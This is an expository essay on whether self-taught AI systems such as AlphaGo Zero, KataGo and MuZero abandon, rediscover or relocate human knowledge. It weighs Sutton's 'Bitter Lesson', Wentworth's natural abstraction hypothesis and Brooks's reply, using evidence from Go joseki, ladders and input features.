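# Whether learned AI systems abandon human-designed knowledge and heuristics

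## What it means for a system to abandon human knowledge

People can write a skill into a computer program as rules and formulas, or the program can learn it through an automatic procedure that adjusts its numerical parameters until its outputs fit a set of examples or earn a reward. The strongest chess programs of the twentieth century relied on the first method. Several programs of the past decade learned by playing against themselves, with little human instruction, and beat the hand-written ones. People had spent centuries working out how to play some of these games well. A learned system might discard that knowledge, rediscover it without help, or still depend on it in less visible ways.

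### Heuristics, features and search

Much of the evidence comes from Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings, called points, of a 19 × 19 grid. Stones of the same colour connected along the lines form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and an opponent who occupies the last of them captures the group. The player who occupies or surrounds more points by the end wins.

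A heuristic is a rule of thumb that people wrote down or built into a program because it usually works. In Go, for example, one heuristic is that players should not fill their own eyes. An eye is an empty point that a group of stones encloses. A group with two eyes is safe because the opponent cannot fill both at once, so a player who fills one of them usually makes the group vulnerable to capture.

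A hand-designed feature is a quantity that people chose to compute from the raw input because they believed it mattered. One example in Go is the number of liberties a group has. The stones on the board already determine this number, but a programmer can compute it in advance and supply it as a separate input.

Classical chess engines combined human-designed knowledge and heuristics. They used a search function to look ahead through possible moves and an evaluation function to score each resulting position, a design that Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, a textbook on games and reinforcement learning, traces to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe the components of Stockfish, the engine that won a leading computer chess championship in 2016. Stockfish scored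 a position as v = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …, where the φs are features such as piece values, pawn structure and king safety, and the ws are weights tuned partly by hand. Its search also used heuristics. Null-move pruning, for example, assumes that passing would be worse than making a move, so if a player's position stays good even after a pass, the engine stops examining it. The assumption fails in positions where every move does damage, and Stockfish had further heuristics to recognise those.

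### Learning from examples and from play

In supervised learning, a program receives examples with the right answers and adjusts its parameters to reproduce those answers. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) used this method to train the first stage of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol that year. Its neural network learned to predict human moves from about 30 million positions in games between strong amateurs, and it was right 57.0% of the time on positions outside the training set.

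The second stage was reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards instead of being given correct answers. The reward here was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and training made moves from won games more probable and moves from lost games less probable. The network played these games against earlier copies of itself, a method called self-play. After this stage, it won more than 80% of its games against the version that had only imitated people. Training that begins with imitation and continues with reinforcement learning has a human-data start.

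A network of this kind is a policy, a rule for choosing actions that usually gives a probability for each action in each situation. A value function estimates how well a situation will turn out. Both make tree search practical. A Go position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can try every sequence. A policy reduces the number of moves to try at each step, and a value function reduces the number of steps, because the search can stop early and use the estimate.

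AlphaGo used Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of positions one simulation at a time. Each simulation started at the current position and followed moves that had scored well so far, that the policy rated highly, or that had few visits. When it reached a new position, the program evaluated it and updated the average scores along the path. The evaluation gave equal weight to the value network's estimate and the result of a rollout, in which a simple policy very quickly played the game to the end. When time ran out, AlphaGo played the most visited move.

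Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, removed the imitation stage. Their program, AlphaGo Zero, has a single network that turns a position s into move probabilities and a value, (p, v) = f(s), and its parameters θ start at random. For each move of a self-play game, 1,600 simulations turn the network's probabilities p into search probabilities π, which are usually much better because the search has looked ahead. The finished game yields a winner, z. Training then reduces the loss

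(z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

where the first term penalises a wrong forecast of the winner, the second penalises move probabilities that differ from those of the search, and the third keeps the parameters small. The improved network guides the next search, which yields better targets for the next round. The first training run lasted about three days and produced 4.9 million games. No human move enters the loop at any point.

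### Four senses of abandonment

Designers can leave human knowledge out of a system's inputs. They can exclude human data, such as game records, from training, and they can exclude human-designed features, such as liberty counts, from the description of each position. Anyone can check this by reading the code.

A trained system can also behave differently from people, whether or not it was given human knowledge. In Go, one measure is how often its preferred move matches a professional's. On a set of professional games, AlphaGo Zero's network matched 49.0% of the moves, while a network of the same design trained on human games matched 54.3%, although AlphaGo Zero was the stronger player. Silver and colleagues took this as a sign that its strategy may be qualitatively different from human play. But the gap is only about five percentage points, and a larger AlphaGo Zero network, trained for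 longer (40 days), came slightly closer to the professionals, matching 51.3% of their moves.

The third sense concerns the internal representation, the network's activity between input and output. A network might make familiar moves without representing a liberty count, or represent the count accurately and use it for moves no person would choose. A reader of *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, a post about the open-source Go program Leela Zero, pointed to positions in which the program cannot determine that a large group is one move from capture. Such failures are evidence against an exact internal liberty count, but the network could still have an approximate one that works on ordinary groups.

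Finally, a field can stop using a human method, and it can later return to it. Most Go programs before AlphaGo used shortcuts for sharing statistics between similar moves in the search tree. The AlphaGo team left these shortcuts out because they no longer seemed to add anything once the program had a good policy network.

A system can abandon human knowledge in its inputs but still show it in its behaviour, as the ladder in Go illustrates. A ladder is a chase in which the attacker threatens capture on every move and the defender's only escape leads into the next threat, often right across the board. AlphaGo received the outcome of ladders as a ready-made input feature. AlphaGo Zero did not, yet ladders still appeared in its play, though surprisingly late in training, whereas human beginners learn them early.

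KataGo, a later program described in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019), starts from random play and uses no human games, but its designer put human knowledge of Go back into the inputs, which include liberties, ladders and areas that are provably safe from capture. When Wu removed these features and two small shortcuts for ending games, training took about 1.55 times as long to reach the same strength. The figure is approximate and comes from runs of about two days, and the features account for only a small part of KataGo's total speed-up. Still, Wu concluded that although AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's successor, succeeds without such features, it is "far from obsoleting them".

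### "From scratch" as a matter of degree

Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, an announcement for general readers, wrote that the program begins with a network "that knows nothing about the game of Go". That is accurate for the network's random parameters. The program around the network is another matter, and the technical paper lists the domain knowledge in it, by which it means everything a designer would have to replace before the program could learn a different game of the same kind:

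1. The rules. The search uses them to work out the position after each sequence of moves and to score finished games, and the program receives the set of legal moves in every position. A game also stops after 722 moves.
2. The scoring method. Self-play games use Tromp–Taylor scoring, a formal version of the rules, because the scoring that people use is not well defined when a game stops before the players have settled their boundaries. Tournament games used Chinese rules.
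3. The board as a grid. The input is a 19 × 19 image, and the network has a matching structure.
4. The symmetries. A Go position keeps its meaning under rotation and reflection, which gives eight versions of each. The designers added all eight to the training data and had the search pick one at random for each evaluation. Apart from the compensation points for the second player, the colours are interchangeable too, so the input always shows the board from the side of the player to move.

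The AlphaGo Zero team removed at least as much human knowledge as it kept. It dropped the human games, along with the first stage of AlphaGo's training, and the hand-designed features. AlphaGo's policy network received 48 planes of information about the board, including liberties, capture sizes and ladders, while AlphaGo Zero's network receives 17, which hold only the stones of the last eight positions and the colour to play. The team also removed rollouts, which in AlphaGo had used a policy based on small stone patterns and a few features that encoded common-sense Go rules, with weights fitted to human games. Finally, AlphaGo Zero is allowed to fill its own eyes, a move that, according to the paper, all previous programs had excluded.

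Silver and colleagues reported that the 2016 AlphaGo's accuracy in predicting human moves fell from 57.0% with all inputs to 55.7% with only the board and the move history, but the two networks they compared differ in size. Between networks of equal size, and without averaging over the eight board orientations, accuracy fell from 55.4% to 54.7%. This small difference still mattered in play. When the networks chose moves without any search, the one that lacked the extra features won only 30% of its games against the one that had them.

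The paper's list leaves out anything that would work equally well for other games. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, Marcus (2018) objects to the phrase *tabula rasa* (blank slate) for that reason. He writes cognition as a function f(a, r, k, e) of built-in algorithms, built-in forms of representation, built-in knowledge and experience, and argues that a true blank slate would set r and k to zero and a to almost nothing. AlphaGo Zero meets none of these conditions. Its programmers built in the tree search and chose convolutional layers, a network structure that recognises the same pattern anywhere on the board. Marcus also infers that AlphaGo's strength comes partly from this built-in structure, because DeepMind's earlier system for Atari video games, which had less built in, would presumably have failed at Go. This inference is weaker, since he cites no experiment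 that tested the Atari system on Go. His description of what the designers supplied is hard to dispute, and it is compatible with the paper's list, which covers only knowledge specific to the game.

Later systems used less human knowledge. AlphaZero, which learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go, did not use symmetries even in Go. It still won 60 of 100 games against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. MuZero did not use the rules in its search. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) reports that it learns a model that predicts rewards, moves and values, and that it matched AlphaZero in all three board games. People still supplied the game itself, which MuZero uses whenever it makes an actual move.

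The Atari systems had no tree search and no game rules, but people still shaped the goal and the interface. Programmers commonly clipped rewards to a fixed range, made the agent repeat each action a set number of times, and preprocessed the screen images. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that adaptive components can replace these heuristics, which many researchers had considered essential, and still perform competitively across the Atari benchmark.

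An experiment with people gives some idea of how much knowledge a learner from scratch lacks. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) had forty people play a simple platform game without instructions. They finished in just under a minute, with about 3,000 key presses. Another forty played the same game with new textures that made ladders and enemies unrecognizable, and they needed about two minutes and 6,500 presses. A reinforcement learning agent took roughly 4 million actions on either version. The new textures made almost no difference to the agent because it had no prior knowledge of ladders, which also helps to explain why it needed so many actions.

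### Local and global optima

Suppose a Go player tries every small change to her usual opening and each one makes her results worse. Her opening is a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves, even though a very different solution would be better. The global optimum is the best solution of all. A very different opening might improve her results, but only after she had relearned the moves that follow it, and she would lose more often until then.

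Whether a policy trained by reinforcement learning improves on one that imitates people depends on how the two are compared. AlphaGo's reinforcement-learning policy was clearly better than its human-imitating policy when each played without search, but the human-imitating policy worked better inside AlphaGo's search. Silver and colleagues guessed that people consider a varied set of promising moves, which gives the search more options to explore, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best move.

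Calling human knowledge a local optimum means claiming that people have refined their methods until small changes no longer help, and that a learner has to abandon those methods to find better ones. AlphaGo Zero's victories over predecessors trained on human games give this idea some support. They do not show how close any of these programs came to the global optimum, which nobody knows for full-sized Go because the game is too large to search exhaustively.

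## Three views of what happens to human knowledge

AlphaGo Zero's victories are consistent with three views of what happens to human knowledge when a machine learns for itself. On the displacement view, learning with enough computation eventually replaces the methods that people built. On the rediscovery view, good learners rediscover many human concepts because those concepts describe the domain well. On the relocation view, human knowledge moves from explicit rules into the architecture, training data, reward, simulator or surrounding code.

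### The bitter lesson

The displacement view owes its best-known statement to Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped to found modern reinforcement learning. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that exploit computation are the most effective "by a large margin". The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* counts this two-page essay among the most influential in current AI research. The argument has five steps:

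1. Computation gets cheaper exponentially. Sutton relies on a generalised form of Moore's law, under which the cost of each unit of computation keeps falling.
2. Researchers plan as if computation were constant, because a typical project ends before much more of it arrives. On that assumption, human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a program.
3. Building in knowledge works at first. Sutton grants that it "always helps in the short term" and adds that researchers find it satisfying.
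4. Later it gets in the way. Time spent on it is time not spent on general methods, researchers become committed to it, and it complicates programs so that they make poorer use of extra computation. Progress levels off.
5. The breakthrough eventually comes from search and learning, the two kinds of method that, in Sutton's view, keep improving as computation grows.

The argument depends most on the fourth step. Computation will become more useful as its cost falls, but a hand-designed feature could still help a program that has more computation. Sutton accepts that knowledge and computation "need not run counter to each other". His reasons for expecting them to conflict in practice concern researchers' habits and the complexity of programs, so they could hold in some fields but not others.

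Sutton's evidence is historical. The chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to build in an understanding of the game. Go programs succeeded 20 years later with search and a value function learned by self-play. His other examples are speech recognition and computer vision. Sutton chose these cases himself and discusses no counterexamples. Chess only partly supports his argument. By his own account, learning played little role in the 1997 victory, and Stockfish still scored positions with hand-designed features in 2016. He writes that efforts to use human knowledge in Go "proved irrelevant, or worse", which is hard to reconcile with KataGo, whose liberty and ladder inputs shortened its training.

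Sutton also objects to built-in knowledge even where it works. He argues that the contents of minds are endlessly complex, so researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects or symmetries and build in only "meta-methods", general procedures that can find such structure themselves. TechTalks' *The real "Bitter Lesson" of artificial intelligence* (2022), a critical reply, describes the resulting goal as recreating the problem-solver instead of solving problems. This goal changes what counts as success. A liberty count that helps a program win more Go games is useful to someone who wants a strong program, but it doesn't show a researcher how a machine could have come up with liberties.

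### The limit of human data

In 2019, Sutton mainly criticized building human knowledge into AI systems by hand. Large language models differ because they use enormous amounts of computation but learn from text that people wrote. Silver and Sutton (2025) argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that relying on human data will hold AI back too.

"Welcome to the Era of Experience" argues that in mathematics, coding and science, developers have already used most of the human data that can improve a strong system, or soon will, and that this data doesn't contain new theorems or technologies. An agent therefore needs data that it generates by acting and observing the consequences, because such data can get better as the agent does. The paper's example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024. It started with about a hundred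 thousand formal proofs written by people, then generated a hundred million more by working with a program that checks proofs. Because AlphaProof started with human proofs, its results cannot show that a system would have done as well without them.

Developers often train language models on the opinions of human raters, who judge an answer before anyone has acted on it. A rater cannot reward a strategy whose merits she fails to see, so Silver and Sutton also expect an "impenetrable ceiling" on what the system can discover. They propose grounded rewards, which measure consequences, such as exam results for a teaching assistant or tensile strength for a system that designs materials. A person can still provide a grounded reward by eating a cake and reporting how it tasted, whereas an expert who rates the recipe on paper is prejudging it.

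Silver and Sutton also worry that a system trained to copy human reasoning will copy its errors. A system trained on human thought 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained 300 years ago would have used Newtonian mechanics. People got past each way of thinking by running experiments and revising their principles. But this history also supports starting with human data, because the physicists who went beyond Newton had studied him first and could still correct what they had learned by testing it. Silver and Sutton come close to saying this when they call for agents that test their "inherited assumptions against reality".

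The weaker form of their claim about the ceiling is that imitation alone will probably not produce superhuman ability in many important fields. The stronger form is that systems trained on human judgements "cannot go beyond existing human knowledge". Recent reports from mathematics challenge any version that attributes the ceiling to starting from human knowledge. The newsletter writer Zvi, in *AI #189*, reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems, reached with an average of about three hours of computing per question. A later issue, *AI #196*, credits Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpoge with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem. Both reports are second-hand, but if they hold up, systems that began with human text have gone well past what people had proved. They don't refute the weaker claim, because developers also train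 language models by reinforcement learning, which goes beyond imitation.

Silver and Sutton keep people involved in the process. They suggest that a neural network could compute the reward by combining measurements according to the user's goal. If the user asks to become fitter, the reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps. The agent learns to increase this reward, and the user's reported satisfaction adjusts the reward function, so a small amount of human data guides a large amount of autonomous learning. They concede that this does not guarantee perfect alignment with what people want, and that systems that think less like humans may be harder to interpret.

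### Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab

Silver left DeepMind in January 2026 to lead Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that he hopes will build a system that can learn without limit. In an interview for WIRED's *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, he compared human data to "a kind of fossil fuel" that had provided an amazing shortcut, and systems that teach themselves to a renewable fuel. He expects superintelligence to discover new forms of science, technology, government or economics by itself, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás de nova aposta bilionária*. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* reports that some researchers at DeepMind, and many at Anthropic and OpenAI, disagree with him about the route and still think language models can go a long way.

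The company's plan is more radical than the 2025 paper. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by its investor Sequoia Capital, describes a "superlearner" with "No pre-training. No imitation." That would rule out even the modest human knowledge AlphaProof started with.

Ineffable has money and staff, but so far the case for its approach rests on earlier systems. It raised $1.1 billion at a $5 billion valuation in April 2026, Europe's largest seed investment according to Kahn's *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (2026). The company had no established commercial product at the time, according to Exame's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás da startup bilionária de IA* (2026). In June it chose Google Cloud to supply its computing, including Nvidia's Vera Rubin processors, according to Stanciuc's *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (2026).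 The six new cofounders Kahn describes in September include three who worked with Silver on AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II. None of these articles reports a trained system or an experimental result.

Sutton made a similar move in July 2026. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he left Keen Technologies, the AI company of game developer John Carmack. He founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. In The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*, Sutton calls current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient". Oak Lab hopes to "one day" build an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts of power (Nichols, 2026, *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*).

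Oak Lab objects to imitation because discovery requires a system to produce variations, evaluate them and keep the best. The Indian Express' *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton's new venture* reports Sutton's claim that generative AI cannot evaluate its own outputs and so cannot make real discoveries. His planned alternative learns as it acts, without storing or replaying data. *The OaK Architecture* (2025), published by the Canadian AI institute Amii, outlines the design. Every component keeps learning, each learned weight has its own learning rate, which the system also tunes, and the agent keeps constructing new abstractions, starting with features. These are examples of the meta-methods that *The Bitter Lesson* recommended. Oak Lab launched with a research programme and a target, but coverage of the launch describes no working agent.

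Ineffable and Oak Lab seem to disagree about simulation. Sequoia's announcement says that Ineffable's agent will learn "in a world built to teach it". In Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Oak Lab's founders defend a "big world hypothesis" that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep correcting its approximations. They also call synthetic data "a big mistake". If they are right, whoever builds a training world has to use human knowledge to decide what to leave out.

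### Why a learner might find the same concepts

Sutton's argument is about what people build into a system and leaves open what the system will discover. Go players value eyes because a group with two of them is safe, whoever is playing. Representing eyes would therefore help any learner that has to keep its groups alive, even if no one has told it about them. The rediscovery view generalises this reasoning.

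John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want), developed the most detailed version. Wentworth (2021), in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, begins with the information about a system that matters far away from it. Let X be the full detail of the system, Y something distant, and f(X) a short summary of X. The summary captures everything relevant to Y if

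P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X))

which means that someone who knows the summary cannot predict Y any better by learning the remaining details. A gear contains a huge number of atoms, but the rest of the gearbox depends on one number, its angle of rotation.

Wentworth argues that such summaries exist because noise and chaos destroy most other information. Suppose balls bounce around a box without losing energy. Their collisions magnify any small uncertainty about their positions until an observer can no longer predict where any ball is. But the total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box stay the same, and these are the kinds of quantity that appear in the gas laws.

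The natural abstraction hypothesis consists of three claims, and Wentworth proposes a kind of experiment for each:

- Abstractability. For most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system holds the information that matters far away. A researcher could simulate a realistic system in detail and measure how much information reaches distant parts.
- Human-compatibility. These summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language. The researcher could check whether the simulation yields concepts that people recognise.
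- Convergence. Many kinds of mind or machine learn approximately the same summaries. The researcher could train different systems in a world whose abstractions are already known and look for those abstractions inside them.

The success of science supports the first claim. Countless things might affect a sled's speed, yet controlling perhaps a dozen of them gives consistent results. Wentworth argues in lecture slides that something like this must be true fairly often for science to work as it does. Language supports the claim that people share concepts. A person can learn what someone else means by a word from a few examples, which would be impossible if every conceivable grouping of things were an equally likely meaning. Neither argument shows that machines will share those concepts.

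The tools to carry out Wentworth's tests did not exist when he proposed them. He hoped eventually to build an "abstraction thermometer", an algorithm that would find the abstractions in any environment and present them in a standard form. *Natural Abstractions* (2023), a review critical of the programme's progress and methods, separates the claim that many systems learn similar abstractions from a particular mathematical description of those abstractions. The review also formalises proofs of several theoretical results, but only experiments can show whether trained networks fit the description.

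The hypothesis allows for a machine that lacks some human concepts. In the discussion below *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth gives the example of a tribe on a tropical island that never encounters snow and has no concept of it. He claims that natural abstractions are approximately discrete, so two minds that both have an intuitive concept of snow will not have slightly different ones. This makes the hypothesis easier to test. If Leela Zero has an approximate liberty count that works on ordinary groups and fails on very large ones, its concept is close to the human one but different, which fits the prediction poorly.

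Several commenters there doubted that a domain has only one good set of concepts. One distinguished a "useful abstraction hypothesis", that compact summaries exist and help, from a "unique abstraction hypothesis", that all good learners find the same ones. The success of science supports the first, but the existence of rival schools within a science counts against the second. Another commenter described traditional Polynesian navigators, who imagine a reference island and track its position against the stars as they sail. Some anthropologists thought the island was a refuge for emergencies, although it didn't have to be real. The navigators and the anthropologists both had working concepts for navigation, but each group struggled to understand the other's.

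A mind's goals and limits also affect which concepts it uses. A commenter pointed out that the best lossless compression of data is the same for everyone, but the best lossy compression depends on what the user cares about. People can keep track of only a few quantities at once, so their concepts may be lossy summaries suited to human memory and goals. A machine with more capacity could keep distinctions that people discard. The same commenter expected "trees" to be a more natural abstraction than "justice", which probably depends on human instincts and their evolutionary history.

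The source of the training data also matters. One reply noted that a system that learns to predict English captions has to learn English concepts, whether or not they are the natural ones. So finding human concepts in a language model is weak evidence that it rediscovered them. A system that learned by self-play is a better test.

Wentworth's explanation, however, doesn't fit Go well. It relies on noise to erase details over distance, but a Go board has no noise, and in a ladder, one stone on the far side of the board can decide whether a group lives. If self-taught programs learn human Go concepts, the likely reason is that the rules make those concepts useful for winning. That is closer to the general rediscovery view than to Wentworth's physics-based explanation.

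### Where human ingenuity goes

About a week after *The Bitter Lesson* appeared, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published a reply, *A Better Lesson*. He argues that the successes on Sutton's list required as much human ingenuity as before, applied in different places. His first example is the convolutional network, which recognises a pattern wherever it appears in an image because its designers built that ability in. He writes that making a network learn this from data would increase the amount of training needed by many orders of magnitude. Sutton also mentions convolution, but as one of the few assumptions that researchers did not discard.

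Brooks also cites a network for self-driving cars that mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. He argues that people do not make this mistake because they know that stop signs are red and perceive colours correctly in different kinds of light. A developer could try to fix the network with many more labelled images, but people would have to collect and label them. Brooks counts this as building in knowledge, just as much as programming a colour-correction stage. He offers no test showing that such a stage would have prevented the error, but his point about labels holds either way, since each label records a human judgement.

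Brooks applies the same reasoning to network architectures, training procedures and specialised chips, all of which engineers design for particular problems. His remaining objections concern the data, money and energy that AI systems need. Large networks need up to billions of examples where a person may need a handful, and only very large companies can afford to train them. He adds that progress in chips is slowing, and that self-driving cars use about 2,500 watts for computation while a human brain uses 20. With these objections, which depend on the state of hardware, Brooks disputes Sutton's assumption that computation will keep getting cheaper. Oak Lab has since adopted the brain's 20 watts as its own target, so closing the energy gap that Brooks cited against Sutton is now one of Sutton's research goals.

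Gary Marcus, who objected to describing AlphaGo Zero as *tabula rasa*, reached a similar position a year earlier. In terms of his division of cognition, AlphaGo Zero's designers removed human games and some built-in knowledge but kept built-in algorithms and forms of representation. Marcus concluded that AI research should pay more attention to innate structure, which is nearly the opposite of Sutton's advice to build in only general methods of discovery.

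Sutton's likely answer is already in his essay: such structure helps at first and holds progress back later. Its difficulty is that he never says how long "the long run" is, so a defender can dismiss any current advantage of built-in knowledge as temporary. A more testable version compares two systems as computation grows. Let H(C) be the performance of a system with human-designed structure after an amount of computation C, and L(C) the performance of a similar system without it. Sutton's argument requires

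H(C) > L(C) when C is small, and L(C) > H(C) when C is large

so the curves have to cross. If the structure instead saves the same proportion of computation at every scale, the curves never cross, and the human contribution is a permanent discount. Wu's test of KataGo without its Go features covered only short training runs, so it cannot tell these possibilities apart.

A recent experiment covers the far left of these curves, where computation is scarce. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes AlexNot, a puzzle-solving program with no neural network. AlexNot searches for a short program that explains each puzzle, guided by hand-written pattern-matchers. It scored 13.33% on the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning on unfamiliar problems, at a cost of $0.000035 per task. Combined with a neural system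 that had won the previous year's contest, it reached 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, and Case and Danger report that the combination beat either part alone. This self-published result shows that a program that relies on built-in knowledge can be very cheap to run. However, Sutton would expect AlexNot's low score, and Case and Danger do not recommend a return to purely hand-written systems.

### Where the views are compatible

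AlphaGo Zero can illustrate all three views. Its designers discarded human games and features, ladders reappeared in its play, and people supplied the grid, the symmetries and the tree search. The views conflict less than the essays suggest, because they mostly concern different things. Sutton writes about what researchers should build into a system, Wentworth about what a system will represent after training, and Brooks about all the human work that made the training possible.

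Sutton can accept a good deal of rediscovery because he wants agents to find the complexity of the world for themselves. If they find objects and symmetries, his methods have succeeded. Sequoia combines two of the views when it expects Ineffable's superlearner to "rediscover and then transcend" human achievements. Systems that rediscover human knowledge can also find new knowledge. One of Wentworth's commenters noted that some ancient cultures had no concept of zero, and that a more intelligent machine might find equally natural concepts that people still lack.

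A commenter on Brooks's post suggested a way to reconcile him with Sutton. The commenter agreed with Sutton that learned detectors for image features beat hand-designed ones, but suggested that designers can still encode knowledge in a form that rules out wrong solutions without ruling out right ones. The commenter added that it is far from obvious how to find such constraints. In Go, AlphaGo Zero kept the rule that a rotated position keeps its meaning, which excludes no good strategy. It dropped a ban on filling one's own eyes, because such moves are usually bad but the ban could also exclude a good one. AlphaZero later did without the symmetries too, so even harmless knowledge may become unnecessary.

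Some disagreements remain. Brooks thinks that AI will continue to need substantial human ingenuity for each kind of problem, whereas Sutton wants people to contribute only the procedures machines use to discover things. Silver and Sutton also write that more efficient ways of thinking than human language "surely exist", and that AlphaProof proves theorems quite differently from mathematicians. Wentworth could accept that a machine reasons differently about the same concepts, but not that capable learners in the same world routinely end up with unrelated concepts.

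### The questions on which they part

A simple version of the displacement view predicts that a learner's behaviour will move further from human practice as the learner gets stronger. The rediscovery view predicts a large overlap, with differences mainly where people have missed something. AlphaGo Zero's rate of agreement with professional moves gives mixed evidence.

Researchers look for human concepts inside a network with probes, simple models trained to detect a named concept in the network's internal activity. The results matter most for the rediscovery view and the related Platonic representation hypothesis, which says that different networks converge on a shared representation of reality. If Silver and Sutton are right about non-human ways of thinking, probes for human concepts may explain less and less of what the strongest self-taught systems do.

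Starting from human data may help a learning system or limit what it can eventually learn. Ineffable is betting that it can do without human data, while AlphaProof used human proofs and then produced a thousand times as many of its own. A fair comparison would train two systems with the same architecture and the same amount of computation, start only one from human data, and run long enough for the other to overtake it. A short comparison would favour the system that started from human data even if Sutton is right.

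Without human knowledge, a system may just take longer to learn. The agent that Dubey and colleagues tested needed far more actions than people did, but cheaper computation can make the extra actions affordable. The system may also be less reliable, if it never learns something that every beginner knows and fails when it needs that knowledge. More computation of the same kind might not fix that.

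Sutton's examples from speech and vision suggest that the pattern also holds outside games, and in the essay "Software 2.0" the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy extended a similar idea to ordinary programming. But Go has exact rules, an undisputed winner and a simulator that can produce millions of games in days. A new drug still has to go through trials that take time, and someone has to decide what the trials should measure. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier reinforcement learning agents never progressed from closed problems like Go to open-ended ones.

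## What self-taught game players keep and drop

Games provide the most detailed evidence of how a program's behaviour compares with human practice, because people have recorded games and written down advice for centuries, and researchers can save copies of a program throughout its training and compare their moves with those records. In this section, a program keeps a human strategy if it ends up playing it, even if nobody taught it the strategy, and drops the strategy if it stops playing it or never starts. A strategy is new if people did not play it before the program did. These labels describe moves, not the concepts inside a network, which researchers have studied separately in AlphaZero.

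### Corner sequences in Go

A joseki is a standard sequence of moves in one corner of a Go board that gives both players an acceptable result. Games usually begin in the corners, where the edges of the board make territory easier to surround, and players have refined these sequences over many generations. Each joseki is a precise piece of human knowledge, so it is easy to check whether a program plays it.

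Silver and colleagues tracked five joseki through AlphaGo Zero's three-day training run. All five, including the small avalanche and the knight's move pincer, appeared in its self-play games without any human example. The researchers dated each joseki by its first appearance, which is weak evidence that the program favoured it. AlphaGo Zero chose the first 30 moves of every self-play game partly at random, to keep the games varied, so a joseki could appear before the program favoured it.

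A second timeline is more informative because it shows which corner sequences AlphaGo Zero played most often at different stages of training. After 10 hours, it favoured a weak corner move. After 47 hours, it most often played the 3-3 invasion, in which a player places a stone on the third line from both edges, inside a corner that the opponent has already occupied. Professionals often play this sequence too. AlphaGo Zero kept the invasion but later found a continuation that people had not known, and came to play it more often than the usual one.

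Silver told a more sweeping version of this story in a 2020 interview, which *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reprints in its collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour. He recalled that over 40 days of training the program discovered all the joseki that people play, then discarded some, such as the knight's move pincer, in favour of its own. The published timeline covers only a handful of sequences from the three-day run, so it cannot show that the program found every human joseki, but it does support his account that human sequences came first and unfamiliar ones later.

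AlphaGo Zero dropped particular sequences of Go moves but kept the general principles that people use to explain why sequences work. According to Silver and colleagues, it learned "fundamental elements of human Go knowledge", among them life and death (which groups can avoid capture), capturing races, endgame play, and the balance between territory and influence over the rest of the board. Dharna and colleagues are therefore only partly right about Go when they write that the real surprise of superhuman game programs was that "they discarded established human strategies".

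The evidence for the principles is less exact than the evidence for the joseki, because a researcher can count how often a corner sequence occurs but has to judge whether a game shows an understanding of influence. Silver and colleagues illustrate the program's progress with three self-play games. After three hours of training, it greedily tried to capture stones, much as a human beginner does. After 19 hours, its play showed the basics of life and death, influence and territory. After 70 hours, it played a balanced game with several battles.

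AlphaGo Zero also kept ladders but learned them late in training, whereas human beginners learn them early. A self-taught program can therefore acquire human knowledge in a different order from people. Silver and colleagues do not explain the delay. One possible reason is that a person can follow a ladder by repeating one simple step across the board, while a network has to learn how stones far apart affect the outcome.

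AlphaGo, which learned first from human data, played the most famous new move in Go in its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016. Move 37 was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an opposing stone to press it towards the edge. The technique was familiar, but players learn to use it on the third or fourth line from the edge, and AlphaGo played it on the fifth. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, AlphaGo had estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a person would choose the move. Learning to imitate people did not prevent the program from finding it.

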